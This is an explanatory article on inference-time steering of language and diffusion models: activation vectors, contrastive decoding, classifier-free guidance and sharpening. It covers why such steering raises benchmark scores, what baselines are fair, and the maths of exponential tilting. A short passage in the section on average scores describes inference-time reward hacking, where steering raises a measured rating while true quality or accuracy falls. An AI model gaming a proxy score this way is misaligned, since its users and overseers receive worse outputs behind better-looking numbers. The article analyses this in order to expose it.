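# Why steered model outputs can score better than unsteered ones, and what that reveals

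## What steering is and how its outputs are scored

Steering changes the output of a generative model, such as a language model or image generator, while the model produces it, without retraining. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. Instead, it alters either the model's internal calculations or the probabilities from which the next piece of output comes. An unsteered model is the same model run without this intervention.

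Steered outputs sometimes score better than unsteered ones. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave an open reasoning model the beginnings of mathematical solutions that had earlier gone wrong, run too long or never finished, and let the model continue them. It reached the right answer in 26.6% of continuations without steering, and in 66.0% with a vector added to its internal state. The second figure is probably a little too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention on the same problems. The improvement still needs an explanation, since the weights were identical in both runs. Researchers have offered several explanations and disagree about how much a higher score reveals about the model.

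### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. For each token in the text, the model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. These vectors are called activations, and the ones passed from one layer to the next make up the residual stream. Each position can draw on earlier positions, so the vector at the last position reflects the whole text so far.

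From that last vector the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At temperature 0.5 the leading token rises to 87%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 45%, but the order of the four tokens never changes.

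The decoding method is the rule for choosing the next token from the probabilities. Sampling draws at random according to those probabilities, so in the toy case at temperature 1 it picks something other than the most probable token about one time in three. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches it as the temperature falls towards zero. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next one, so one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

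Much of the evidence on steering comes from diffusion models, another kind of image generator. A diffusion model starts with pure random noise and uses a trained network to predict the noise in the current picture (*Guidance Matters*, 2026). It removes part of that noise, then repeats both steps until an image remains.

### Where an intervention can act

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. Researchers usually build the vector by running the model on two contrasting groups of examples and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces the approach to Turner and colleagues, who in 2023 used the difference between opposing prompts, and to Rimsky and colleagues, who averaged such differences over many examples to get a steadier direction. For their two groups, Lu and colleagues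 used the model's own attempts at problems, separating those that reached a correct answer within a set length from all the rest. The vector is the same at every position, but its effect varies because later layers process it together with what the model was already computing.

An intervention can also act later, on the logits. Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a strong model, or a model given clean input, assigns a higher probability than a weak model or one given corrupted input does. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the change that the prompt makes to the model's prediction at each step. In diffusion models it acts on the predicted noise, and a number called the guidance scale sets how strongly, as *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) explains.

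The last opportunity to influence the result comes when choosing among several outputs. The simplest method is majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common one. Voting isn't strictly steering, because it changes neither activations nor probabilities, but published methods often combine the two and report a single gain. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) adds a random number to each token's logit and uses the same numbers for every question. It tests many such sets of numbers, each on a small batch of problems, then keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote over their answers.

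### What "better" can mean

The most straightforward score is accuracy against known answers, as on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems used throughout this literature. An answer also counts as wrong if it runs out of room or the marking program cannot read it. Lu and colleagues derived their vector from attempts that were both correct and reasonably short, so some of the rise to 66.0% may reflect solutions finishing in time. Multiple-choice scores can also be ambiguous. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors towards particular answers and then reassigned the letters A, B and C. On a dataset of social norms, the vectors mostly kept favouring the old letter, whatever it now stood for. On another dataset, they followed the meaning. A rise in the original score could not have shown whether a vector favoured the letter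 or the meaning.

Other scores measure a target trait, such as truthfulness, politeness or attention to a given topic. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) showed early on that a model can score well on such a trait without being useful. The benchmark asks 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions and counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness as well. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

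In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat ordinary prompting at producing certain personality traits, but the steered text was less relevant to the question (44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting) and less coherent (49.3, compared with about 88). Judged by the trait score alone, steering would have looked as good as prompting. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately scores whether the text contains the desired concept, whether it reads fluently, and whether it follows the instruction.

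In a preference rating, a rater judges which output is better overall. The rater may be a person, a preference model (trained on human choices to predict which output people would prefer) or a model judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs). In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023), human raters in a blind comparison preferred a chatbot's guided answers 75% of the time. Model judges cost far less than people but do not always agree with them. Macocco and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on about 1,200 texts. Agreement was 0.78 on the presence of the concept and 0.46 on following the instruction, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

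The same change can raise one of these scores and lower another. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) lowered the sampling temperature of Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with no instruction or reasoning training. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.8% to 62.8%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares answers to everyday requests with those of a stronger model, fell from 7.05 to 5.29.

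### Why the baseline matters

The gain from steering is the difference between the steered and unsteered scores, so it depends partly on the decoding method used for the unsteered run. Karan and Du report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling, and 74.8% with their own method, power sampling. Power sampling favours whole answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Its gain is 25.2 points over ordinary sampling but 5.8 over low-temperature sampling.

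Decoding alone can change a model's score. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to the right answer on a four-option multiple-choice question and 20% to each wrong answer. Sampling is right 40% of the time, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option, is right every time. If the right answer instead has 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the other two have 15% each, sampling is right 30% of the time and greedy decoding is always wrong.

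| Decoding method | Right answer leads (40%, against 20%, 20%, 20%) | Wrong answer leads (30%, against 40%, 15%, 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.25 | 84% | 23% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

In the second case, a moderate drop in temperature does no harm because it first makes the two rare wrong answers less likely. Only a larger drop does harm, by shifting probability to the most likely answer, which is wrong.

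Over a whole test of this kind, sampling scores the average probability of the right answer, while greedy decoding scores the share of questions on which the right answer is the most probable. If eight questions in ten resemble the first case and two resemble the second, sampling scores 38% and greedy decoding 80%. If the proportions are swapped, they score 32% and 20%. Majority voting behaves much like greedy decoding. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) proves that as the number of votes grows, its accuracy on a question approaches 100% if the right answer is the single most probable one, and zero otherwise. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) points out that voting amplifies the error when the right answer is not the most probable.

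The example holds exactly only for answers one token long. With longer answers, greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, which may not begin the most probable whole answer. For example, the right answer might have a probability of 40%, while two wrong answers have 30% each and share a different first token. That shared token has a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding picks it and gets the answer wrong.

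The choice of baseline matters more in some cases than in others. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how often a model mentions objects that are absent from the image it describes. On one model the error score was 57.4 with plain sampling, 51.8 with a form of contrastive decoding, and 50.0 with plain greedy decoding, so the contrastive method beat sampling but not greedy decoding. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) examined the effect of asking models to reason before they answer, and there the baseline mattered little. Five models showed nearly the same average gain on MATH-500 under greedy decoding as under sampling at temperature 0.7, with a difference of 0.2 or 0.7 points depending on the comparison prompt. Temperature may partly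 explain the contrast between the two papers, since Bendre and colleagues sampled at 1.0, which is further from greedy decoding. A gain over a sampled baseline is therefore worth checking, but it may still hold.

### Four explanations for a higher score

The most encouraging explanation is latent ability, meaning that the unsteered model can already do the task but rarely does so under ordinary sampling. Karan and Du interpret their results this way, concluding that pretrained models reason better than current sampling methods reveal. If this explanation is right, the unsteered model should produce correct answers given enough attempts. Researchers check this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The gain from steering should also persist when the question format changes. If a paper credits a particular vector or contrast with drawing out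 the ability, a dummy intervention that changes outputs by a similar amount without that vector or contrast should raise scores much less.

Rater bias is a possible cause outside the model, since a rater may reward the side effects of steering. *Guidance Matters* found that turning up the guidance scale raises the scores that common preference models give to images, even after the colours have become garish and the images have begun to degrade. If rater bias explains the gain, the gain should shrink under a different kind of rater, and producing the side effect without steering should raise scores by much of the same amount.

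Steering may also raise the average score by removing unlikely outputs, many of them bad, even if the best output is no better than before. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance narrows a language model's next-token probabilities. If reduced variety explains a gain, outputs should grow more alike as the score rises, and lowering the temperature should give a similar improvement. The steered model's advantage should also fade, or even reverse, when both models get many attempts at each problem.

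The remaining explanation is that the comparison was too easy. The unsteered model may have used a poor decoding method, in which case the gain disappears when it uses a better one. Its answer threshold may also have been off. If a model says "no" too readily to yes-or-no questions, pushing all its answers towards "yes" will raise its score without making it better at telling the cases apart. Shifting every answer by the same constant should then reproduce the gain, with fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Bendre and colleagues tested this on 9,000 questions about whether an object appears in an image. Greedy decoding scored 85.49%, and greedy decoding with the best single constant scored 86.86%, higher than any of the three contrastive methods they studied. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already called such methods' results on this benchmark misleading. A similar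 problem affects tests with more than two answers. On a chemistry task, Dufour and colleagues found that their random logit changes raised accuracy partly by making the model name the most common class more often.

None of the four excludes the others. When greedy decoding lifts the first multiple-choice question from 40% to 100%, the model already favoured the right answer, its answers lost all variety, and sampling was a weak baseline. A single gain can also have several sources. On MATH-500, the full method of Dufour and colleagues raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% under greedy decoding to 81.3%. Sampling at temperature 0.7 and taking a majority vote, with no change to the logits, reached 77.7%. Sampling and voting are therefore enough for 14.4 of the 18 points. The other 3.6 points, left for the altered logits and the selection among them, may be partly due to chance.

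## How reweighting a model's own probabilities can raise a score

### Why ordinary samples are not a model's best

Steering makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. This can raise a score because a model's ordinary samples imitate its training data, which varies in quality.

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the training text. Training lowers the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss does not measure whether the text is true, well written or useful.

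Suppose that 70% of the answers to some question in the training data are right and the other 30% make the same mistake. If the model gives the right answer a probability of $u$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln u-0.3\ln(1-u).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $u=0.7$. At $u=0.99$ it is 1.39, because the logarithm heavily penalises the model every time the mistaken answer appears. A perfectly trained model therefore makes the mistake in 30% of its samples but never makes it under greedy decoding.

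*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves, under idealised assumptions, that next-token training pushes a model towards good coverage, which means giving enough probability to nearly everything in the data, including rare high-quality answers. Such a model also gives probability to the poor text in the data. Image models have a similar problem. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on cluttered pictures from the web, when its users would rather have a clean image of a single subject.

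In open-ended writing, always choosing the most probable output tends to produce short, repetitive text, as Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contrastive Decoding*. Ordinary sampling drifts off topic as unlucky choices accumulate. Steering methods are designed to produce better text than either approach.

### Four ways to reweight

Most of these methods replace the model's probabilities $p$ with new probabilities $q$ of the form

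$$q_\lambda(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\sum_{x'}p(x')\,e^{\lambda r(x')}.$$

Here $x$ is an output, either a single token or a whole answer. The steering signal $r(x)$ measures how strongly the method favours that output, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the intervention. Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. The distribution $q$ is called an exponential tilt of $p$, and equals $p$ when $\lambda=0$. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) justifies this form on the grounds that, among all distributions that reach a given average signal, the tilt differs least from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

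**Low temperature.** Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ has the same effect as raising each next-token probability to the power $\alpha=1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_{\text{temp}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})^{\alpha}}{\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Since $p^\alpha=p\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log p}$, raising $p$ to the power $\alpha$ is a tilt of strength $\alpha-1$ whose signal is the token's own log-probability.

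**The power distribution.** This applies the same operation to whole answers:

$$p_{\text{pow}}(x)=\frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^{\alpha}}.$$

Its signal is the log-probability of the complete answer. Both methods are forms of sharpening, which moves probability towards outputs that are already likely under the model. Karan and Du prove that the two methods are not equivalent, though people often assume they are. The probabilities in their printed example add up to only 0.90, but a corrected version also shows the difference. Suppose a model writes two-token answers from the letters a and b, with the probabilities in the second column below, and the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

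| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| ab | 40.0% | 39.5% | 51.0% |
| ba | 27.5% | 30.0% | 24.1% |
| bb | 27.5% | 30.0% | 24.1% |

Low temperature squares the total probability of each first token. The weights are $0.45^2=0.2025$ for `a` and $0.55^2=0.3025$ for `b`, so it favours `b`. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete answer before adding. The weights are then $0.05^2+0.40^2=0.1625$ for `a` and $2\times0.275^2\approx0.1513$ for `b`, so it favours `a`. Low temperature even makes the most probable answer, `ab`, slightly less likely than under ordinary sampling.

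Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where an early token can have a high probability because it leads to many continuations, even if none of them is very likely. The power distribution gives more weight to a token that leads to one highly probable solution. This helps only if probable solutions tend to be correct.

**Contrastive decoding.** Li and colleagues take their signal from a second model. Repetition and topic drift are more common in small language models than in large ones, so a small model's preferences help to identify the large model's bad habits. The method scores each token by

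$$\log p_s(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_w(x_t\mid x_{<t})\quad\text{if}\quad p_s(x_t\mid x_{<t})\ge\beta\max_v p_s(v\mid x_{<t}),$$

and gives every other token a score of minus infinity. Here $p_s$ belongs to the strong model and $p_w$ to the weak one. The condition on the right is the plausibility cutoff, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. The token with the highest score is the most probable one under a distribution proportional to $p_s/p_w$, restricted to the tokens that pass. That distribution is a tilt of the strong model with the signal $-\log p_w$. Li and colleagues search for high-scoring text instead of sampling from it.

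The following three tokens show why the method needs the cutoff, assuming that all other tokens score lower.

| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Ratio | At least 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | yes |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | no |

C has the highest contrast, even though the strong model gives it a probability of only 0.01. The cutoff removes any option whose strong-model probability is less than a tenth of the highest, which here means below 0.05. This removes C and leaves B with the highest contrast. Li and colleagues found a more extreme case in practice. In a sentence that called for the year 1961, the strong model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the token still had a higher contrast than the right answer because the weak model gave it an even lower probability.

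The cutoff also prevents errors when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, so the contrast was almost zero and, without the cutoff, worse tokens scored higher. No other token can have even a tenth of that probability, so the cutoff leaves the right ending as the only candidate.

Greedy decoding would have chosen A in the three-token example. Whether B is better depends on whether the weak model is wrong to give A a high probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small models also get a lot right, including much of grammar and common sense. In those cases the contrast penalises a correct choice.

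**Classifier-free guidance.** This method runs one model twice, with and without the prompt $c$. For text, Sanchez and colleagues compute

$$\log q(x_t)=\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\gamma\left[\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

up to a constant, where $\gamma$ is the guidance scale. Rearranged, this becomes

$$q(x_t)\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\left(\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\gamma-1}.$$

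A scale of 1 gives the ordinary model, and larger values favour tokens that the prompt has made more likely. Sanchez and colleagues used a scale of 1.5 on standard benchmarks. At that scale, if the prompt raises one token's probability from 5% to 20% while another's stays at 30%, the first token's weight becomes $0.2\times4^{0.5}=0.4$, which is more than the second's unchanged 0.3.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability of the prompt given the output. Guidance therefore favours outputs that make the prompt easier to guess. Such outputs are usually relevant but not necessarily correct.

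For diffusion models, *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) derives the same ratio formula for the noisy image at each step. Other methods replace the unprompted model with a weaker version of the model, which makes guidance similar to contrastive decoding.

### What a vector does to the probabilities

Activation steering changes activations and not probabilities, but just before the output layer the two amount to the same thing. The model computes the logit of token $i$ by multiplying its last activation vector $h$ by a fixed list of numbers $w_i$. Adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $\lambda$ gives

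$$w_i\cdot(h+\lambda v)=w_i\cdot h+\lambda\,w_i\cdot v.$$

Each logit moves by an amount that depends on the token but not on the text. The new probabilities are proportional to $p_i\,e^{\lambda w_i\cdot v}$, which is a tilt by the signal $w_i\cdot v$. Adding a fixed list of biases to the logits would have the same effect. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) proves the general rule that, for distributions of this exponential type, tilting by a signal that is linear in the features is the same as shifting the parameter that multiplies those features.

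However, a vector cannot produce every possible list of biases, because an activation vector usually has a few thousand entries while the vocabulary may have a hundred thousand tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains that the output layer therefore restricts a model to a small subset of the possible next-token distributions. A vector meant to raise one token's logit will generally change many others too. Many models also rescale the last activation vector before computing the logits, so if the vector is added before that step, the bias is only approximately constant.

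At an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform the vector before it reaches the logits. Write $f$ for those layers and $W$ for the output matrix whose rows are the $w_i$. For small $\lambda$,

$$W f(h+\lambda v)\approx W f(h)+\lambda\,W J(h)\,v,$$

where $J(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h$. This matrix depends on the activations and hence on the text, so the same vector produces different biases in different places. Neural networks often contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves that step's output at zero, while adding 1 to an input of 2 passes through in full. A vector can thus have a strong effect on one prompt and none on another. Later positions also draw on the altered activations at earlier ones, which adds a further indirect effect.

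The result is still a set of positive probabilities, so we can always describe it as a tilt by defining the signal as $\log(q/p)$ afterwards. But that signal isn't available in advance, and the steering vector alone doesn't determine it.

### When the average score rises

Let $s(x)$ be any score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a rater's mark out of ten. The question is how its average changes as steering gets stronger. For a fixed signal $r$, differentiating the logarithm of $q_\lambda$ gives

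$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log q_\lambda(x)=r(x)-\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r],$$

because the derivative of $\log Z$ is the average signal. An output becomes more likely if its signal is above the current average and less likely if it is below. Multiplying by the score and summing over outputs gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[s]=\sum_x s(x)\,q_\lambda(x)\left(r(x)-\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[r]\right)=\operatorname{Cov}_{q_\lambda}(s,r).$$

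The covariance is positive, and the average score therefore rises, when outputs with a higher signal tend to have a higher score among those the steered model currently produces. This relation is a standard identity, which the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies to imperfect measures of human preference. If the score is the signal itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. A method that steers towards a rater's marks and is graded by the same rater will therefore never score worse on average as its strength increases, provided that it samples exactly from the tilt.

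For right-or-wrong scoring, the formula simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Cov}_{q}(s,r)=A(1-A)\left(\bar r_{\text{right}}-\bar r_{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

where $A$ is the current accuracy and the bars denote average signals. Accuracy rises if right answers have a higher average signal than wrong ones. For a given difference in signal it rises fastest at 50%, and it stops changing once every sample is right or every sample is wrong.

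The sign of that difference can change, as it does on the earlier four-option question, where a wrong answer leads with 40% and the right one has 30%. The signal there is the log-probability. As the temperature falls, the leading wrong answer gains weight in the wrong answers' average signal, until that average exceeds the right answer's signal. This happens at a temperature of about 0.62, where accuracy peaks at just under 31%.

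Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, give the exact gain at any strength:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}_{p}\left(s,\frac{q}{p}\right).$$

The ratio $q/p$ is how many times as often the steered model produces an output as the unsteered model does. In the earlier question, the right answer is the most likely one, with a probability of 40%. A temperature of 0.5 multiplies that probability by 1.43, which raises accuracy by about 17 points, to about 57%.

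These formulas hold whether or not the score measures quality. For example, a model might have four equally likely answers, two long and two short, with one correct answer in each pair. A rater gives every long answer 8 and every short one 6. If the signal is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, a strength of 1.1 raises the share of long answers from 50% to 75%. The average rating rises from 7 to 7.5, while accuracy stays at 50%. If the long answers had been wrong more often than the short ones, accuracy would have fallen as the ratings rose. Gaikwad describes the general case, in which the measured score has positive covariance with the signal and the true value has zero or negative covariance with it.

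Combining several raters reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Sargood and colleagues learn how to combine easily obtained scores to predict one that is harder to obtain, such as human judgement, and show that an imperfect prediction can still guide steering in the right direction. They also show that one output can beat another on every easily obtained score and still be worse on the score being predicted.

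A signal that helps at low strength may do harm at high strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, under this kind of tilt, the true score either keeps moving in one direction as strength increases or turns exactly once. It might rise and then fall, which the paper calls reward hacking, or fall and then rise. As stated, though, the theorem is too general. The true score turns at most once if average quality turns at most once as the signal increases, as in the four-option question, where quality goes from wrong to right to wrong. If quality alternated more often, the true score could turn several times. A gain at one tested strength is therefore weak evidence about the next.

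### When the sampler misses its target

Practical methods often fail to reach the target distributions that the formulas describe. Low-temperature sampling does reach its target, because its formula specifies how to sample each token. Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require the weight of every possible continuation at each token, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Karan and Du instead use a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. This comparison doesn't require a sum over all answers, and with enough repetitions the samples approach the power distribution.

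In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) find that practical numbers of repetitions are far too small. They conclude that this algorithm and two later ones mostly keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest. One of the later methods develops 64 partial answers in parallel. Within 64 tokens, the weight was concentrated on about eight of them, and by the end of generation the surviving answers had only six distinct beginnings among them.

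Matching the power distribution exactly can produce worse answers than approximating it. Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it directly, which is no longer steering but shows what the target looks like. With a pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the outputs collapsed into overly short answers. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If tokens average 90%, a particular 50-token answer is about 200 times as probable as a particular 100-token answer, and a power of 4 turns that factor into more than a billion. Under ordinary sampling, the far greater number of possible long answers makes up for the low probability of each one, but the power distribution largely removes this effect.

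Guidance for text has a milder version of the problem. Sanchez and colleagues write the reweighted distribution for a whole text as the product of the reweighted token distributions, but this omits the normalising constant at each step. Those constants depend on the text so far, so sampling token by token does not give the whole-text distribution, for the same reason that sampling at low temperature does not give the power distribution.

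At each noise level, guided diffusion reweights the distribution of noisy images. To sample from the reweighted distribution of clean images, it would have to reweight the clean images first and then add noise, which generally gives a different distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran thus disprove the common belief that guided diffusion samples from the reweighted distribution of images.

A one-dimensional example that can be solved exactly demonstrates this. The values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 with the prompt and 2 without it, and both curves have the same centre. The table applies the resulting formulas to two common samplers: DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which does not.

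| Guidance scale | Variance of the reweighted target | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

Both samplers narrow the outputs more than the target does, and the difference grows with the guidance scale. In another example, with two well-separated clusters, the target is almost identical to the unguided distribution for the chosen cluster, yet guidance still shifts the samples.

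Later theory describes what the samplers do instead. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact distribution for deterministic sampling, which is the reweighted distribution multiplied by a correction. At scales above 1, the correction penalises images whose path from noise passes through regions where the predictions with and without the prompt disagree strongly. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds a similar departure from the reweighted distribution in diffusion models that fill in masked symbols, present at every positive guidance strength but small when guidance is weak. According to a summary in *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), Chidambaram and colleagues showed in 2024 that strong guidance concentrates samples at the edges of the target class in simple one-dimensional cases,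 and that a small prediction error can then push them outside it.

The exact gain formula still holds despite these complications, as long as the unsteered sampler could also produce every output the steered one can. It depends only on the actual ratio $q/p$ that the steered sampler achieves, though the simple signal in the textbook formula may be a poor guide to that ratio.

Guidance can also help for a reason unrelated to the target. Bradley and Nakkiran split the quality of guided images into the quality a perfect network would achieve and the quality lost to the real network's errors. Guidance may raise the ideal quality or reduce the loss from errors. In their toy example, a small network predicted well near the main cluster of data and badly elsewhere, and guidance kept the samples near that cluster. Part of the gain from guidance may therefore come from avoiding regions that the model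 learned badly.

### How much probability counts as an ability

Even if steering only reweights a model's outputs, that doesn't show that the unsteered model had the ability. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an unsteered language model sampled at temperature 1 gives some probability to every text that fits within its length limit, including correct proofs of unsolved conjectures. So does a program that picks tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000. It produces any particular ten-token answer with a probability of one in $10^{50}$, but that doesn't mean it knows the answer.

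To mean anything, the claim needs a number. The simplest is the probability $p$ that one unsteered sample is correct. With $N$ independent samples, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses this formula to relate $p$, the probability that a model gives an optimal response, to the success rate of best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a hundred responses, the method finds an optimal one 63% of the time if $p$ is 1%, but only about 0.01% of the time if $p$ is one in a million. It is reasonable to say that a model has a latent ability when $p$ is 1%, but a success at one in a million is hard to distinguish from luck.

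Chen and colleagues define a more general measure, the coverage profile:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

Here "Cov" stands for coverage, not covariance. The distribution $\pi$ is a reference, such as the training data or an expert's answers to the question $x$, and $\hat\pi$ is the model. The coverage profile is the share of reference answers $y$ that the model gives at most $1/N$ of their reference probability. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling succeeds with roughly $N$ attempts if and only if this share is low.

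Average training loss is a less reliable guide, because a model can improve on average while giving too little probability to rare good answers. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the model's KL divergence from the data kept falling. The profile usually can't be computed for a real model because the probabilities behind the training data are unknown, so researchers use repeated sampling instead.

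The size of the reweighting also matters. If an answer has a probability of one in a million and steering makes it appear half the time, the steering signal has raised its odds about a millionfold. In sharpening, the signal is the model's own log-probability, so the information comes from the model. A reward model or a trained steering vector can add information from outside the model.

In the extreme case, let $g$ be the output distribution of a much better model and set the signal to $\log(g/p)$. At strength 1, the tilted distribution is $p\,e^{\log(g/p)}=g$, so the weaker model's answers have the same distribution as the better model's. The added ability comes entirely from the signal, even though the weaker model's weights are unchanged and it already gave every answer some probability.

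## Benchmark comparisons of contrastive decoding and guidance in language models

Whether steering raises a score depends on how well its signal matches quality, so only experiments can show whether it helps on real tasks. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 reported gains in language models, which later work has tried to explain, extend or dispute.

### Open-ended writing

Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022 to produce longer text. They gave a model the first 32 words of a news article, Wikipedia page or story and had it continue for 256 tokens. For the strong models, they used OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (trained weights), and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. They paired each with the smallest model in its family as the weak model, which had 125 million parameters for OPT and about 100 million for GPT-2.

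They used three automatic scores. Diversity falls when a text repeats its own word sequences. Coherence is the similarity in meaning between prompt and continuation, as measured by a separate model. MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, and is higher the more alike the two collections are statistically. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text:

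| Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive decoding with search | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Contrastive decoding with sampling | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Contrastive decoding with search, no plausibility cutoff | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Nucleus sampling, the standard method for this kind of writing, draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, here 95%. Greedy decoding gets a fairly high coherence score because repetitive text stays on topic. Contrastive decoding scores higher than nucleus sampling on coherence and, by a smaller margin, on MAUVE. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrastive scores instead of searching for the highest-scoring text, they kept nearly all of the coherence gain but lost the MAUVE gain. The contrast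 therefore seems to keep the text on topic, while the MAUVE gain depended on the search as well.

Human raters also judged contrastive decoding more coherent than nucleus sampling, preferring it 2.6 times as often when averaged over both models and all three kinds of text. For fluency the ratio was only 1.4, and raters found nucleus sampling more fluent for stories by GPT-2 XL. They also compared contrastive decoding with typical decoding, another form of sampling, but not with greedy decoding.

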